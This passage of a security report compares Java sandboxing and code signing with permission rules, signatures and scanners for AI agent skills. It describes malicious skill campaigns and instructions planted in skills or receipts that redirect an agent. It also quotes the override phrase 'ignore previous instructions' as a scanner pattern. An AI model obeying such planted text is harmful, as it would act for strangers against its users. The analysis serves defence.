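The browser supplied the policy for applets, so brittle policies can't explain why the sandbox failed to contain them. To study that failure, Holzinger and colleagues collected 87 exploits from public databases and a security research company, cut each one down to the code it needed, and tested it in an isolated environment. After discarding those that didn't run and merging those that did the same thing, they had 61. Of these, 56 bypassed the sandbox completely, three revealed private information and two made the system unavailable.

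They found nine recurring weaknesses, and an exploit could use more than one:

| Weakness | Exploits using it, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Use of internal Java classes that applications should not reach | 32 |
| Loading classes that should be out of reach | 31 |
| Giving the attacker's own classes full permissions | 31 |
| Using Java's self-inspection features to reach methods and variables | 28 |
| Confused deputies in Java's own library | 22 |
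| Methods that behave differently depending on their immediate caller | 22 |
| Method handles, a newer way of referring to methods | 21 |
| Flaws in rebuilding stored objects, and confusion about types | 9 |
| Running code so that it passes any permission check | 7 |

Percentages calculated from this table would describe the collection rather than attacks on the public, because the research company supplied 52 of the original 87 exploits.

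Many of these weaknesses existed because the Security Manager ran in the same process as the code it was meant to restrain. Java's library contained internal classes that could turn the checks off, and Java used a list of restricted packages to keep applications from accessing them. The list grew from four entries in Java 1.7.0 to eight a few updates later and 47 in the version of Java 8 current at the time of the research. Evidently, nobody had known at the start everything that needed protection.

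The confused deputies are more instructive for designers of permission systems. Some library methods skipped the walk down the stack and checked only their immediate caller. If hostile code could get a trusted class to make the call, the check passed and the method ran. More than 20 exploits depended on permissions gained implicitly in this way, while only four abused code that had raised its permissions explicitly, as doPrivileged does. Holzinger and colleagues suggest that explicit increases are easier to control, but say more research is needed to confirm this.

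In three other exploits the runtime walked the whole stack, but every check passed because the attacker's code wasn't on it. This could happen, for example, when a trusted class interpreted a script that the attacker had supplied. The runtime found only trusted code on the stack, because the script was just text that the trusted class was reading.

### What plug-in hosts lost

Browsers had stopped running applets long before JEP 486. As of Java 24, a program that tries to enable the Security Manager fails with an error, according to Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*. Oracle recommends using containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own controls instead.

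Some developers objected. Many Java programs load plug-ins, extra components that other people have written, and the Security Manager could give a plug-in fewer permissions than its host. On an OpenJDK mailing list, Mathieu (2024), in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, asked for a simpler replacement. The host would run a plug-in inside a block of code with its own limits, such as a ban on starting other programs or on opening files outside the working directory. Alex Buckley of Oracle replied that this amounted to intercepting calls to Java's library. Buckley and Mullan had already written in JEP 486 that the maintainers had designed and tried several such mechanisms but found the requirements too varied to justify any of them. They suggested that hosts rewrite a plug-in's bytecode as it loads.

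Mathieu answered that not every project could manage this and that new Java releases might break it. Developers might also create tens of home-made versions that behaved differently and opened security holes. A plug-in that shuts down its host is a nuisance that operators can spot. File access worried Mathieu more, because Java offers several ways to open a file and a plug-in might read confidential settings.

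The objection is strong against Oracle's advice, because a container around the host gives the host and all its plug-ins the same limits. It is weaker as a defence of the Security Manager. Mullan and Buckley argue that malicious code has countless ways around its permission checks, and the 56 complete escapes in Holzinger and colleagues' collection support this. The hosts mainly lost a useful guard against mistakes in well-meant plug-ins. To guard against such mistakes, Pressler recommends a shallow sandbox, in which the plug-in can reach its surroundings only through a very limited set of commands.

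An agent's harness is also a plug-in host. It loads skills by several authors, some of whom may be hostile, into one running agent, and it would be useful to give each skill different permissions.

### Permission rules in today's agents

Java's experience suggests that if a harness makes users list everything a job requires, many will grant far too much. It also suggests that rules based on the text of a command will miss operations that rules enforced by the operating system catch, and that rules based on who asked for an operation will work only if the harness can identify who asked.

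The skill format's "allowed-tools" field avoids the brittleness of Java's policies only because it forbids nothing. If an author forgets to list a tool, the user gets an extra permission prompt, whereas a missing Java permission stopped the program. The Agent Skills specification warns that support for the field may vary between agents. AgentOps' *Codex Skill API Contract*, a third-party project's notes on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, says that Codex ignores the field.

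Other rules in current products do restrict the agent, and they sit at different depths in Pressler's sense:

| Rule | What it examines | What it covers | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "allowed-tools" in Claude Code | Tool names and command patterns; it approves but never blocks | Calls during the turn in which the skill starts | The skill's author |
| Deny rules in Claude Code | Tool names and command patterns | All skills and requests | The user or an administrator |
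| Path permissions in GitHub's Copilot CLI | File paths, which it guesses from the text of shell commands | Shell commands, file operations and searches | The user |
| The local sandbox in Codex | File writes and network access, through the operating system | Commands on the user's machine | The user or an administrator |

Copilot decides whether a shell command stays inside the permitted folders by splitting the command's text into pieces and looking for any that resemble file paths. GitHub warns users that this detection has limitations. Any check that reads only the command's text can miss file access, because a command can run a script that opens files not named in the command. GitHub also reminds users that a shell command can do anything their account can do, including installing packages and deleting files.

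Codex makes its check at a lower level. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes default settings for local use under which the operating system blocks network access and allows writing only in the active workspace. The wording of a command therefore doesn't matter. This is a simple deep sandbox of the kind Pressler recommends, and it is easier to trust than a rule that has to interpret commands. It also applies the same limits to every skill in the session, much as a container does to a host and its plug-ins.

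Both companies also provide something close to Java's AllPermission. Codex has a built-in profile, "danger-full-access", that removes the local restrictions. OpenAI's *Permissions* says users should choose it only when they intend to give such broad access. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses permissions. According to Anthropic, the harness in that mode approves every call that reaches the mode check, except for a few actions that no mode approves automatically. Java developers used AllPermission because writing a precise policy took too much work, and people who run agents face the same temptation.

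An administrator can at least take the decision away from a skill's author by making Claude Code ignore "allowed-tools" in personal and project skills. The tools listed there then go through the organisation's own rules and the ordinary prompts. Administrators in the 1990s could have written a similar central policy for Java, but they would have had to list the permissions every program needed, because Java's policy language did not allow deny rules. A Claude Code administrator can write a few deny rules and leave everything else alone.

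### Can a harness tell whose instruction it is carrying out?

Stack inspection could rely on the call stack because the runtime itself kept it, and a program couldn't remove itself from it except through flaws like those in Holzinger and colleagues' collection. When an agent calls a tool, the corresponding record lists only one caller, the model. The expense skill isn't listed because its sentence about sending the report is text that the model has read, just as the hostile script was text that a trusted Java class was interpreting. Skills are meant to work this way, whereas in Java it was a flaw that three exploits used.

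The harness has a record of which skills it has loaded, so it could treat every skill in the context as a caller. No skill could then use another's permissions, but the agent might be left with none. If *U* is what the user allows and *D*(1) to *D*(*m*) are the permissions of the loaded skills, the agent would get only *U* ∩ *D*(1) ∩ … ∩ *D*(*m*). Suppose the user has loaded the expense skill, which needs the receipts and the mailbox, and a skill that renames photographs, which needs only the photo folder. The intersection is empty, so neither skill can do its job. If the harness also counted documents as callers, the agent could do nothing after reading a receipt, because a receipt has no permissions of its own.

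Real sessions would run into this quickly. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users start up to six skills with a single message, and a skill's text stays in the context during later turns, so the intersection would keep shrinking as the session went on.

Claude Code's "allowed-tools" field works in nearly the opposite way. A skill's approvals apply to the turn, not to the skill's own instructions. If the expense skill lists the mail tool, the agent can use that tool for the rest of the turn without asking, even when text in a receipt prompted the message. Implicit gains in permissions like this one caused Java far more trouble than doPrivileged did. Anthropic limits the gain by ending the approval when the user sends the next message, and the user's deny rules still take precedence.

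The field that removes tools also expires at the user's next message, which is less welcome because the skill's instructions stay in the context and can still influence the model. If an honest author uses the field to block the mail tool, the block ends with that message.

The harness can attribute an action to a skill in two cases. One is when the action comes from a script, because the script's location on disk shows which skill it belongs to. A change to Codex's code, *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata*, let a skill's author declare the network and file access the skill needs in a file separate from SKILL.md, but left enforcement to a follow-up. By the time of a later change by Celia Chen, preserved in a copy of the code called *Agent IDE*, Codex used the declared profile to choose a sandbox for the skill's scripts. This is close to Java 1.2's protection domains.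 Before Chen's change, a skill with an empty list of permissions ran in a read-only sandbox. Afterwards, Codex treated the empty list as if the skill had declared no special limits. Java 1.2, by contrast, gave almost no permissions to code with no entry in the policy.

The other case is a skill that runs in its own context. Pressler mentions a compromise between simple and path-dependent sandboxes, in which permissions depend on which thread (one of a program's parallel sequences of instructions) makes the request. Similarly, in Claude Code, a skill's author can set a field that makes the skill run in a subagent, a separate instance of the model that receives the skill's text but none of the user's conversation. The subagent can have its own tools and permissions. Users can also set this up themselves by defining a subagent and loading the skill into it in advance. The harness still can't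 trace a call to a particular sentence, but it can trace it to a context that contains one skill and whatever the subagent has read since it started.

The expense skill could work this way. Its subagent could read the receipts but would have no mail tool, and the main agent would send the finished report if the user asked. The separation is weak where the subagent's result returns to the main conversation as text. Pressler describes a similar nuisance in Java, where the developer has to transfer the record of permissions by hand when work passes from one thread to another. The developer could at least transfer that record exactly. When the main agent reads the subagent's report, the harness can label the text with its source, but it can't determine how much the text influences the model's next call.

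## Code signing: what a signature proves and what it does not

A harness can't determine which sentence in a model's context led to a tool call, but it could at least establish who published each skill, as code signing did for mobile code. A digital signature on a package shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since. Signing software handles the package as a string of bytes, without interpreting it, so the method works as well for a SKILL.md file as for a compiled program.

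### From identity check to revocation

Microsoft's Authenticode, introduced in 1996 and still the standard on Windows, is a typical scheme. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, in *Certified Malware* (2017), describe how it works:

1. The publisher generates two matching keys, a private key to keep secret and a public key that anyone may have.
2. A certificate authority, usually a company that vouches for publishers, checks the publisher's identity. It then issues a certificate containing the publisher's name and public key, signed with the authority's own key.
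3. The publisher computes a hash of the program, a short string that comes out differently if anyone alters the program.
4. The publisher signs the hash with the private key. Anyone can check the result with the public key, but only the holder of the private key could have produced it.
5. A timestamping service can add a signed record of the date. Certificates expire, usually after one to three years, and the timestamp keeps the program valid after that.
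6. The user's machine computes the hash again, checks it against the signature, and checks that the certificate leads back to an authority the machine already trusts.
7. If a certificate turns out to be in the wrong hands, the authority revokes it by publishing a notice, which the user's machine has to look up.

A successful signature check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but it does not test what the program does. Whether the signer is the publisher named in the certificate depends on the certificate authority's identity check and on how well the publisher guarded the key.

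### ActiveX: a signature in place of a sandbox

Compiled ActiveX controls had no sandbox, so security depended entirely on the user's decision about the signature. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, Internet Explorer checked the signature only when it downloaded a control, and treated any control already on the disk as safe.

Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996) defends this choice on grounds of accountability. A program from an unfamiliar website might reformat the user's disk, and a user who didn't know its publisher could neither contact nor pursue anyone. Signatures would identify publishers, and Microsoft expected that publishers who had to answer for their code would increasingly offer software online that was as trustworthy as the software in shops. Microsoft agreed that a sandbox was often the right approach and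 used one for Java applets in Internet Explorer, but argued that richer programs had to go beyond the sandbox and needed accountability instead. It also acknowledged that Authenticode "doesn't verify that software is free of bugs and malicious intent".

The argument had some force in 1996. People already bought boxed programs that could do anything on their computers, and they relied on the publisher's name. Internet Explorer 3.0 refused unsigned controls by default, whereas Netscape Navigator 3.0 didn't check signatures on its plug-ins.

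### Exploder, Quicken and Li Gong's challenge

Fred McLain, a Seattle-area programmer, tested the argument with a control called Exploder. It shut down Windows 95 ten seconds after loading and, on PCs that allowed this, switched off the power. McLain posted it in June 1996 and by late August had signed it with a personal certificate from VeriSign, a certificate authority.

Microsoft replied that Authenticode gave users proof of who had published the control, so they knew whom to hold responsible. Microsoft and VeriSign also accused McLain of breaking the publishers' pledge not to sign malicious code. After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked the certificate, the first time it had done so without the holder's permission. But Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check for revoked certificates, so Exploder kept shutting down users' computers until they installed version 3.0.1.

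Supporters of ActiveX considered this a success, because the system had identified a hostile publisher and withdrawn the certificate. However, McLain had announced what the control did and its effect was obvious, whereas a thief would conceal both the control's purpose and its effect.

In early 1997, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, demonstrated on television an ActiveX control that was harder to notice. It looked for the finance program Quicken on the user's PC and added a bank transfer to the payments waiting there. When the user next authorised a batch of payments, the extra one would go to the bank with the rest. Windows let any program the user ran change Quicken's files, so the control didn't have to break into Quicken or the bank. The user could have identified a suspect from a signature only after connecting the missing money with a web page visited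 some time before.

Bob Atkinson, Authenticode's architect, defended the scheme in the RISKS Digest (1997), an internet forum about computer risks, by arguing that anyone who signs code takes explicit legal responsibility for it. Li Gong, the Java security architect who worked on protection domains, replied that accountability was "a potential, not a reality", because there might be no record to use as evidence and software companies had never accepted serious liability for their products. Jerry Leichter pointed out that the signature, which was the evidence, was stored on the machine under attack, where a hostile control could erase it. Leichter also rejected the comparison with software sold in shops, because boxed software cost money to produce and passed through many parties that kept records, while online distribution made an attack cheap and more anonymous.

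Gong also challenged Microsoft to explain how someone could configure Windows 95 to let an ActiveX control read and write files in only one directory. Windows 95 had no way to give a control less access than its user had. Java could already limit a program's file access to one directory, whether or not the program was signed, if a developer customised the Security Manager.

Two other replies described harm for which no signer was clearly to blame. Brent Laminack imagined two controls. One saves a menu of the computer's commands, including the command that erases the disk, to a file. The other does routine housekeeping by running every command in a file of the same name. Together they erase the disk, although each does exactly what its publisher promised. David Hopwood was more concerned about honestly written controls that had bugs. An attacker could take over such a control from a web page,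 and anyone tracing the attack would get only as far as the publisher that signed the control.

O'Reilly gives an example of a signed control that can do harm without a bug. A computer company signs a control that deletes temporary files left by software installers, but the control takes the file's name from the web page that loads it. Someone else's page can therefore make it delete a file the user needs. The signature covers the control but not the page's instructions to it, so an attacker can use the company's control as a confused deputy.

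A Java 1.1 applet with a trusted signature could leave its sandbox, under the same all-or-nothing trust model as ActiveX. Java 1.2 and Internet Explorer 4.0 instead used signatures to help decide which permissions Java code received. But O'Reilly warns that a compiled ActiveX control on the same page made those permission limits irrelevant.

### Malware with valid signatures

When O'Reilly described Authenticode, it knew of no case in which someone had secretly released a malicious signed control. Other kinds of signed malware later became common. Kim and colleagues started from 1,053,114 signed malicious Windows files, the oldest signed in 2003, and closely studied a small set of certificates. They judged that someone other than the owner had probably controlled 72 of the certificates, and found that authorities had issued 27 to people impersonating legitimate companies. One family of malware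 infected developers' computers and copied itself into the software they were building, which the developers then signed without knowing it was infected. From 180 such computers, the malware could reach 93,016 machines.

They also found that some of the malware carried a signature copied from a legitimate program. A copied signature can't match the new file's hash, yet it could cause 34 antivirus products to stop detecting known malware. The flaw is in how those products check signatures, not in signing itself.

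Revocation is supposed to limit the damage from a stolen key, but the certificate authority has to choose a date from which it applies, and signatures timestamped before that date stay valid. Suppose an authority issues a certificate in January. The publisher signs a legitimate program in March, a thief steals the key and signs malware in May, and a researcher discovers the malware in September. Revoking from September would leave the malware's signature valid, while revoking from January would also invalidate the legitimate program's signature. Revoking from April would invalidate only the malware's signature, but the authority may not know when the theft happened.

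*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) measured how well certificate authorities revoked certificates that had been used to sign malware. Industry rules required authorities to revoke an abused certificate within seven days of a report, unless its owner had reasonable cause for delay. On average, they revoked certificates 171.4 days after the malware appeared. Authorities set the wrong revocation date on 62 certificates, which left 402 malicious files valid. Another 788 certificates didn't contain an address where a computer could check whether they had been revoked.

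The largest study so far is by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (2026). They collected 3,216,113 signed malicious files and 43,286 certificates. "Malicious" here includes both malware and "potentially unwanted programs", such as adware. The headline totals combine very different cases:

| Signature on the file | All malicious files | Malware only | Certificates |
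|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid: wrong format, or doesn't match the file | 1,287,115 (40%) | 1,092,762 (82%) | 20,672 |
| Certificate from a publicly trusted authority | 1,913,973 (60%) | 228,206 (17%) | 23,252 |
| Certificate from an untrusted source | 15,035 (0.5%) | 9,872 (0.7%) | 8,259 |
| Total | 3,216,113 | 1,330,838 | 43,286 |

(Some files and certificates count in more than one row.)

Windows normally detects the first and third kinds and warns that the developer is unknown. According to the paper's text, invalid signatures account for 89.5% of the abuse, but by the counts in its table they account for 40% of all the files and 82% of the malware. Either way, most signed malware fails a proper check.

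The files in the second row are a more serious problem for Microsoft's original argument, because Windows showed them as coming from a verified developer. About 88% of them are unwanted programs rather than malware. Kim and colleagues note that publishers of such programs typically obtain their certificates legitimately. In those cases the identity check worked, and the publisher was willing to sign unwanted software under its own name.

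Zhao and colleagues found that 2,072 (17.56%) of the 11,797 certificates that came from trusted authorities and had signed malware were revoked. The percentage is of those 11,797, not all 43,286. In the smaller 2017 study, 24% were revoked. When Zhao and colleagues ran Microsoft's checking tool, 91,346 of the 228,206 pieces of malware in the second row still passed.

Some of these certificates may be impossible to revoke. Windows requires an authority to sign its revocation notices with the key of the intermediate certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. Once the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that key, and then it can't sign a notice that Windows will accept. The malware's signature stays valid because it is timestamped. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates met the conditions.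 One major authority confirmed that, for this reason, it could not revoke a certificate they had reported.

Revoking one certificate may also achieve little if the attacker can get another. After Sectigo, a certificate authority, revoked two certificates that an attacker had used to sign malware, the same attacker obtained 16 more from it under fake identities. A one-year certificate from DigiCert, another large authority, cost $539, so a profitable criminal could easily afford a replacement.

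The study can't show what share of signed software is malicious, because it started from files that antivirus products had already flagged. It also can't show how attackers usually get trusted certificates. It identified the method for only 602 of the 23,252, mainly because certificate authorities rarely publish a reason for revocation.

### Where signatures work

Signing works well for checking whether two things come from the same source. A program can automatically accept an update signed by the publisher of the original. The user already trusts that publisher, and no one without the publisher's key can supply an update that the program will accept. Signatures also let Microsoft's SmartScreen, which checks downloaded programs, build a reputation for each publisher over time.

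Apple combines mandatory signing with other protections on the iPhone. It reviews apps before they enter its store, the operating system confines each app to its own files and the permissions the user grants, and Apple can revoke a developer's certificate. The signature supports all of these. A developer can't alter an app after review without invalidating its signature, and can't avoid a ban by offering the app unsigned. Some malicious apps have passed review, but even those start inside a sandbox, unlike signed ActiveX controls.

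### What skill marketplaces offered by late 2026

The Agent Skills specification doesn't define a signature. Vercel's registry has separate listings for official skills and for audits, and identifies a skill by its repository and the repository's owner, so in practice the author's identity is an account on a code-hosting service. HOL's public catalogue of agent plugins shows whether a publisher has claimed a listing, but HOL describes owner verification and its trust scores as "listing signals, not a safety certification". Microsoft acknowledged a similar limit of Authenticode in 1996.

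An account is weaker evidence than a signature, because the repository behind a skill can change hands. AIR, the security firm that ran the June 2026 experiment with a skill's outside documentation page, reports that 925 skills already in use by 134,000 agents were hijacked through takeovers of their repositories. If an agent accepted new versions only with the original author's signature, someone who took over the repository would also need the author's private key to send it an update.

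Some marketplaces use hash pinning instead. They record an identifier computed from the exact version they reviewed, and the agent should install only that version. Pinning fixes what the user gets but doesn't establish who wrote it. It was far from universal. Red Hat (2026) warned in August that updates to Claude Code plugins, which are packages that can include skills, came with no version pinning or content hash, so a user who reinstalled a plugin got whatever was in the repository at the time.

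Even when a marketplace pinned its plugins, the agents didn't always enforce the pinned version. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* disclosed in September 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had installed it. Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that by 21 September Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw, Microsoft had not, and Google was retiring its product instead.

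Users can also pin skills themselves. *We pinned every AI skill we run to a hash* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how the firm Workloft did this for all 60 skills, plugins and related packages on its main agent machine. A daily check compares every file with its recorded hash, and the firm normally waits 14 days before it trusts a changed skill again. In the firm's own test, the check gave the right answer in all ten cases, while an existing scan missed six of the planted changes, including a line added to a skill's instructions. The hash check flags any change to a file, whether or not the change looks suspicious, so it raises the same alert when an honest author corrects a spelling mistake.

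Neither a signature nor a pin covers text that a skill fetches later. A hash of the skill's folder would have stayed the same throughout AIR's experiment, which Hoppe (2026) reconstructs in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*.

Companies have stricter options. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* describes private repositories where developers get employer-approved plugins, with a record of which machines downloaded each version. GitHub lets administrators require that Copilot skills come only through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. JFrog and GitHub are building systems closer to Apple's than to Microsoft's, although approving a plugin doesn't restrict what it can do once it runs.

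### A signature on the expense skill

A signature on a skill proves who wrote its instructions, but not that they are safe to follow. Suppose the small firm that wrote the expense skill signs it, including the instruction to send the report to the firm's accountant. The signature is equally valid for the firm's employees and for a stranger, but the instruction is safe only for the employees.

A company could therefore configure its agents to load only skills that it has signed itself. The harness could enforce this rule without interpreting any prose. The rule would work because a skill's author and users have the same employer and, in this example, the same accountant. It would also exclude the million public skills that make the format attractive. If a public skill carried another firm's signature, a careful user might at least question why its expense procedure ends with an email. But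 a thief can also sign a skill, and Zhao and colleagues' data show that a certificate with a company name on it isn't hard to get.

Employees who use only their firm's signed skills still face the problem of O'Reilly's file-deleting control. The signature covers SKILL.md but not the receipts the agent reads while following it. If a receipt contains a stranger's instruction and the model obeys it, the agent acts for that stranger even though the skill is correctly signed.

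Accountability could work better for skills than it did for ActiveX in one respect. A harness can send its log to a server that the skill can't reach, which addresses Leichter's objection about erased evidence. The log can show that the agent emailed the accounts and which signed skills it had loaded at the time. If it had loaded several, blame could be as hard to assign as with Laminack's two controls.

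## Scanning skills in public marketplaces

A company can limit its agents to skills it has signed, but a public marketplace accepts skills from strangers. In early 2026, publishing on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, according to the security company Snyk (2026). Marketplaces have since begun to check what skills contain. Because nobody can prove what a model will do with written instructions, marketplaces rely on scanners, which look for signs that a skill is malicious or insecure and give a judgement.

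Published figures for the share of skills that are bad range from under 1% to nearly half, largely because they measure different things. A skill is vulnerable if it has a weakness or a risky feature, whether or not its author meant harm. It is suspicious if a scanner has flagged it, and confirmed malicious only if people have examined it and judged it to be an attack.

### How a scanner reaches a verdict

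The simplest scanners use pattern rules to search a skill's files for suspicious text, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it, the location of stored passwords, or the phrase "ignore previous instructions". Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they don't show why a skill does something.

Many scanners also trace how data moves through the bundled scripts. A script may have a harmless reason to read a password file or to contact a server, but one that sends the file's contents to a server deserves attention.

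A language model can then read the instructions and compare them with the skill's description. In the expense skill, it could flag the instruction to email the report, which the description doesn't mention. Some researchers add a trial run, in which an agent uses the skill inside a sealed container with fake passwords in it, while monitoring software records the files it opens and the servers it contacts. This shows what actually happened, but only in that run.

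Scanners combine these methods differently. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. In Cisco's Skill Scanner, the language model can add to the rules' findings but can't remove any. NVIDIA's SkillSpector has a model review all the findings and drop those it can't confirm. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard gives most of the work to an agent that explores the files, audits them and then reviews its own findings. Using a model cost from a small fraction of a cent to 55 cents per skill, and the more expensive scans were not more accurate.

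### The ClawHub campaign

At the start of February 2026, Oren Yomtov of Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent. SC Media reports that they found 341 malicious skills, 12% of the marketplace, and linked 335 of them to one campaign, which they called ClawHavoc. Secure Blink's *Open Claw Marketplace Flooded with 341 Malicious Skills* dates the attackers' first uploads to 27 January and counts more than 230 malicious packages by 1 February.

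The skills looked like useful tools, but their installation instructions tricked users into running commands that the attackers controlled. Trend Micro found closely related skills that installed Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that criminals rent to steal private data from Macs.

OpenClaw's founder first let users report skills. OpenClaw then announced that VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service, would scan everything on ClawHub. ClawHub hashes each uploaded skill and sends the full package to a VirusTotal tool that analyses it with a language model, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. It blocks downloads of skills that VirusTotal classifies as malicious and puts warnings on suspicious ones, according to Cyber Security News' *OpenClaw Partners with VirusTotal to Secure AI Agent Skill Marketplace*. It also rescans every active skill daily.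 IT Digest quotes OpenClaw's warning that this was "not a silver bullet".

ClawHub's clean-up of malicious skills took months. Trend Micro found that skills ClawHub had taken down were still in its GitHub repository and on other skill sites. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, collected ClawHub's public skills on 20 April and confirmed 627 as malicious, 552 of them from just two publishers. Another 20 of the 627 came from an account that Snyk had publicly named in February for mass-producing malicious skills. By 15 July, ClawHub had removed all the malicious skills from the two main publishers, and only 23 of the 627 could still be found in its records, each labelled malicious or suspicious.

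ClawHub has since adopted SkillSpector and AI-Infra-Guard alongside its own rules. Yang and colleagues collected reports on about 85,000 ClawHub skills, and SkillSpector's recommendation for 45.8% of the skills was not to install them.

### What the large studies counted

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the best-known figure, that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable. They collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. The percentage refers to the 31,132 left after they removed duplicates, placeholders and skills whose repositories had disappeared. Their scanner combined pattern rules with language models, and they checked it against 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand. It found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills in that sample, and 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable.

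"Vulnerable" here covers both deliberate theft and carelessness, such as letting a skill install whatever version of another package is newest. The researchers say their method can't reliably separate the two. They found patterns that strongly suggest malice in 5.2% of skills, but did not confirm an attack in each. Skills with scripts were about twice as likely to be vulnerable as those with only instructions.

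Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, tried to confirm which skills were malicious. They started with 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces and used pattern rules and a language model to narrow these to 4,287 suspicious ones. In trial runs with fake passwords and keys, 762 showed warning signs. Two researchers independently reviewed each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the rest were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as password managers. The marketplaces removed 147 of the 157 within 30 days after the researchers reported them.

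The researchers labelled 632 harmful or risky elements in the malicious skills, and 84.2% of these were in SKILL.md files rather than scripts. Some were commands for the agent to run, and others were attempts to influence its decisions. A scanner that examined only the scripts would have missed most of them.

The true figure could be higher or lower than 157. Liu, Chen and colleagues call it a lower bound because 1.9% of the unconfirmed candidates they sampled turned out to be attacks. But when Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157, they found clear malicious intent in only 95. They reclassified 34 as harmless and left the rest out of their tests because the intent was unclear or the skill was risky but not malicious.

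Skills with security issues are easily miscounted as malicious, as happened with Snyk's figures. Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,984 skills. Of these, 1,467 had a security issue of some kind, 534 had a critical one, and reviewers confirmed 76 as malicious. Yet the headline of Snyk's own blog post read "1467 Malicious Payloads", and *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated that number as a count of malicious payloads.

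In the following table, a dash means that the study reported no separate figure of that kind:

| Study | Skills examined | Vulnerable | Suspicious | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | 8,126 (26.1%) | – | – |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 1,467 (36.8%) | 534 (13.4%) | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | – | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 (0.16%) |
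| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | – | 620 (0.4%) | 400 (0.27%) |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | 66,157 | – | 2,473 (3.7%) | 627 (0.95%) |

The last column also varies with the date and the marketplace. ClawHub hosted its own skills and was the target of a mass campaign, while the marketplaces that Liu, Chen and colleagues studied mainly indexed public code repositories. Snyk's reviewers did not have time to examine everything their scanner flagged, so their 1.9% is also a minimum.

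### Scanners that disagree

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gathered 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub for *Malicious Or Not*. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Differences between the skills can't fully explain the variation in these rates, because scanners also disagreed about identical skills. Of the 27,111 skills from skills.sh that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

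The researchers suspected that many alarms were false because scanners looked at each skill in isolation. They sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model classifier had flagged, and had a model compare each skill with the rest of its repository's code and documentation. A skill that handles passwords, for example, looks less strange inside a project for managing passwords. Of the 2,887 combinations of skill and repository they could assess, 15 (0.52%) were in repositories that still looked suspicious.

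That percentage covers only skills that two scanners had already flagged. It also doesn't apply to ClawHub's 46.8%, because the researchers had no repositories to compare ClawHub's skills with and left them out of this test. A matching repository is evidence of good faith, but a skill that has one can still be unsafe. The expense skill would fit well among its author's other bookkeeping tools and would still send another user's accounts to the wrong accountant.

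*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three of ClawHub's scanners with human judgement. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. Two annotators examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, and marked those with a definite concern that a person should review. In estimates weighted to the pool of 276 skills from which the sample came, the best scanner flagged 61% of the skills that deserved review and the worst flagged 22%. About a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged also deserved review. A skill could deserve review without being malicious, so these results don't show that the scanners missed most attacks.

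### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On the 98,380 skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues collected, of which 157 are malicious, it would raise about 141 true alarms (90% of 157) and about 4,911 false ones (5% of 98,223). Fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real.

In general, if a fraction *b* of skills is malicious, and the scanner catches a fraction *c* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is tiny, most alarms are false unless *f* is also tiny. For half the alarms in this example to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless skill in 700.

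The same hypothetical scanner would do much better during an outbreak:

| Collection of skills | Malicious | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two marketplaces, January 2026 | 157 of 98,380 | 141 | 4,911 | 3% |
| ClawHub, April 2026 | 627 of 66,157 | 564 | 3,277 | 15% |
| ClawHub, early February 2026 | 341 of 2,857 | 307 | 126 | 71% |
| A test set with equal halves | 100 of 200 | 90 | 5 | 95% |

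Developers usually test their scanners on a collection like the one in the last row, while a marketplace in a quiet month is closer to the first. Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more attacks. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that its scanner wrongly flagged only 1.13% of 1,500 harmless files but caught 76.9% of the malicious ones. In the first collection, about one in ten of its alarms would be real.

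A scanner's alarms can still be useful if people review them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' scanner reduced 66,157 skills to 2,473 candidates, few enough for a team to check. If a marketplace shows every alarm to its users as a warning, the users have to do that review themselves.

### How accurate the scanners are

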